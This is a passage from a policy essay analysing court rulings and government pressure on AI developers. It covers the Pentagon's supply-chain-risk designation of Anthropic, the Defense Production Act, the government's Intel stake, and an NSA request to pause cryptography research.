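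Lin counted the DPA threat against the government, reasoning that Hegseth could hardly have considered Claude essential to national security on February 24 and its maker a likely saboteur on February 27. This seems to be her weakest inference. A government can badly need a product and distrust the company that makes it, and it might then consider either compelling the company or replacing it. The March emails are harder to explain, as are the White House's April talks with Anthropic about using its new model, Mythos.

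### Why the appeals court disagreed

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, relied on the wider definition in Section 4713. It covers a risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and the majority read this to include a company acting in good faith. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and more than once it had refused tasks from government users. Anthropic could not switch off an installed model, but the majority found this irrelevant because the Pentagon would need new versions and Anthropic would train those too. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute, according to Bot Mutiny.

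One of Lin's findings weakens this reasoning. The main refusals on record involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model instead of the version for national security work. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing, but this is equally true of the models that would replace Claude. The majority's stronger point is that the Pentagon could not know how a future Claude would behave when the company and its customer disagreed about a mission.

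The two courts also drew opposite conclusions about free speech from the same dates. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had worked with Anthropic through years of public advocacy and acted only when the company refused a contract term (quoted in Reason, *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026). Lin noted that nobody in the government had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the press. The timing doesn't show which judge was right, because Amodei's statement of February 26 was both the final refusal and a public criticism. The breadth of Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings is better evidence of a wish to punish, but the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the narrower exclusion.

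Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought that "manipulate" must mean something deceptive because it appears in a list with "sabotage", and that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted by ABC News). She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and being designated. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

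On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (2026) that it would probably agree. In the meantime the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it, while Lin's order protects Anthropic's other business.

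Hegseth used the urgent procedure in Section 4713, which is not an emergency law. The procedure allows an agency to exclude a supplier first and hear its objections later. The appeals court held that the need to move quickly justified this. The exclusion has no end date. If the ruling stands, the court's reading of "manipulate" will also apply in peacetime and to the heads of other agencies. Higgs counts court precedents among the legacies of a crisis, and this ruling could become one.

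### What the government threatened and what it did

The government has used the DPA to make AI developers hand over information. There is no public evidence that it has used the act to force a developer to supply or retrain a model, or to change its terms. Routine priority orders are harder to rule out, because they are common in Pentagon contracting and a company that fills one willingly has no reason to announce it.

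Competition among developers may explain why Hegseth chose to exclude Anthropic rather than compel it. Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for classified work, and other leading companies had accepted them for unclassified work. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. A DPA order would have started a legal fight over a product the Pentagon believed it could replace. If one developer moved far ahead of the rest, compelling it would become more attractive.

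A threat to use the Act can also work without an order. Rozenshtein thought Hegseth needed only to make his threat credible, since uncertainty about Title I could frighten a company into complying. Anthropic refused, so the best-documented threat failed. Threats that succeed may never reach a court, so lawsuits will tend to make threats look less effective than they are.

The reporting rule and the Anthropic dispute show that administrations of both parties consider the DPA usable against AI developers, and that a new president can end such a use on the first day in office. Two cases are too few to show how often governments keep these powers. The government never exercised the Title I power over Claude, so it had nothing to give back. Neither case depended mainly on a race with China, since Biden emphasized AI safety and Hegseth wanted control over military operations. A fairer test of the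 ratchet effect would be an order that the government justified by the race and that a developer had to obey for several years.

### Pressure without emergency law

Governments can influence a company without an emergency or the DPA. In August 2025 Trump demanded that Lip-Bu Tan, the chief executive of the chipmaker Intel, resign over his ties to China. About two weeks later Intel agreed to sell the government roughly 10 percent of its shares for $8.9 billion. The government paid with money already meant for Intel under chip programs that Congress had funded.

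The deal gave the government no seat on Intel's board and commits it to vote with the board on most matters, so it has less control than its stake suggests. But shares do not expire, so presidents can keep them for decades without renewing anything, and Congress would have to pass a law to force a sale. H.R. 7688's limit on government stakes would not have stopped the purchase, because it covers only acquisitions under the DPA.

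Voluntary agreements have lasted longer than Biden's reporting rule. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the government's AI Safety Institute test their new models before release. The Trump administration renamed the institute and changed its mission, but the institute kept working with both companies. So the government still learns some of what Biden had required developers to report. But companies can withdraw from these agreements, and developers that never sign one don't have to report anything to the government.

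In early December 2026 The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography and limit any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency (Digg, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*, 2026). Both companies had told the government about weaknesses their models had found. They announced no pause in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on December 5. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

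A request like this is useful in an urgent case because the NSA can make it in a day and the companies can accept the parts they find reasonable. It also avoids a public order, which might tell attackers where to look. But a request comes with no published finding, expiry date or vote on whether it should continue. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), opposes slowing the research because other countries and companies will make the same discoveries.

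The NSA tried something similar in the early 1980s, when it persuaded many academic cryptographers to send it their papers before publication so that it could ask for changes. The arrangement was voluntary and faded as open research grew, without Congress having to repeal anything. An AI developer today might find it harder to stop cooperating, because it may also sell to the government. The D.C. Circuit's ruling allows an agency to treat restrictions it objects to in a developer's product as a security risk, even if the developer is honest about them.
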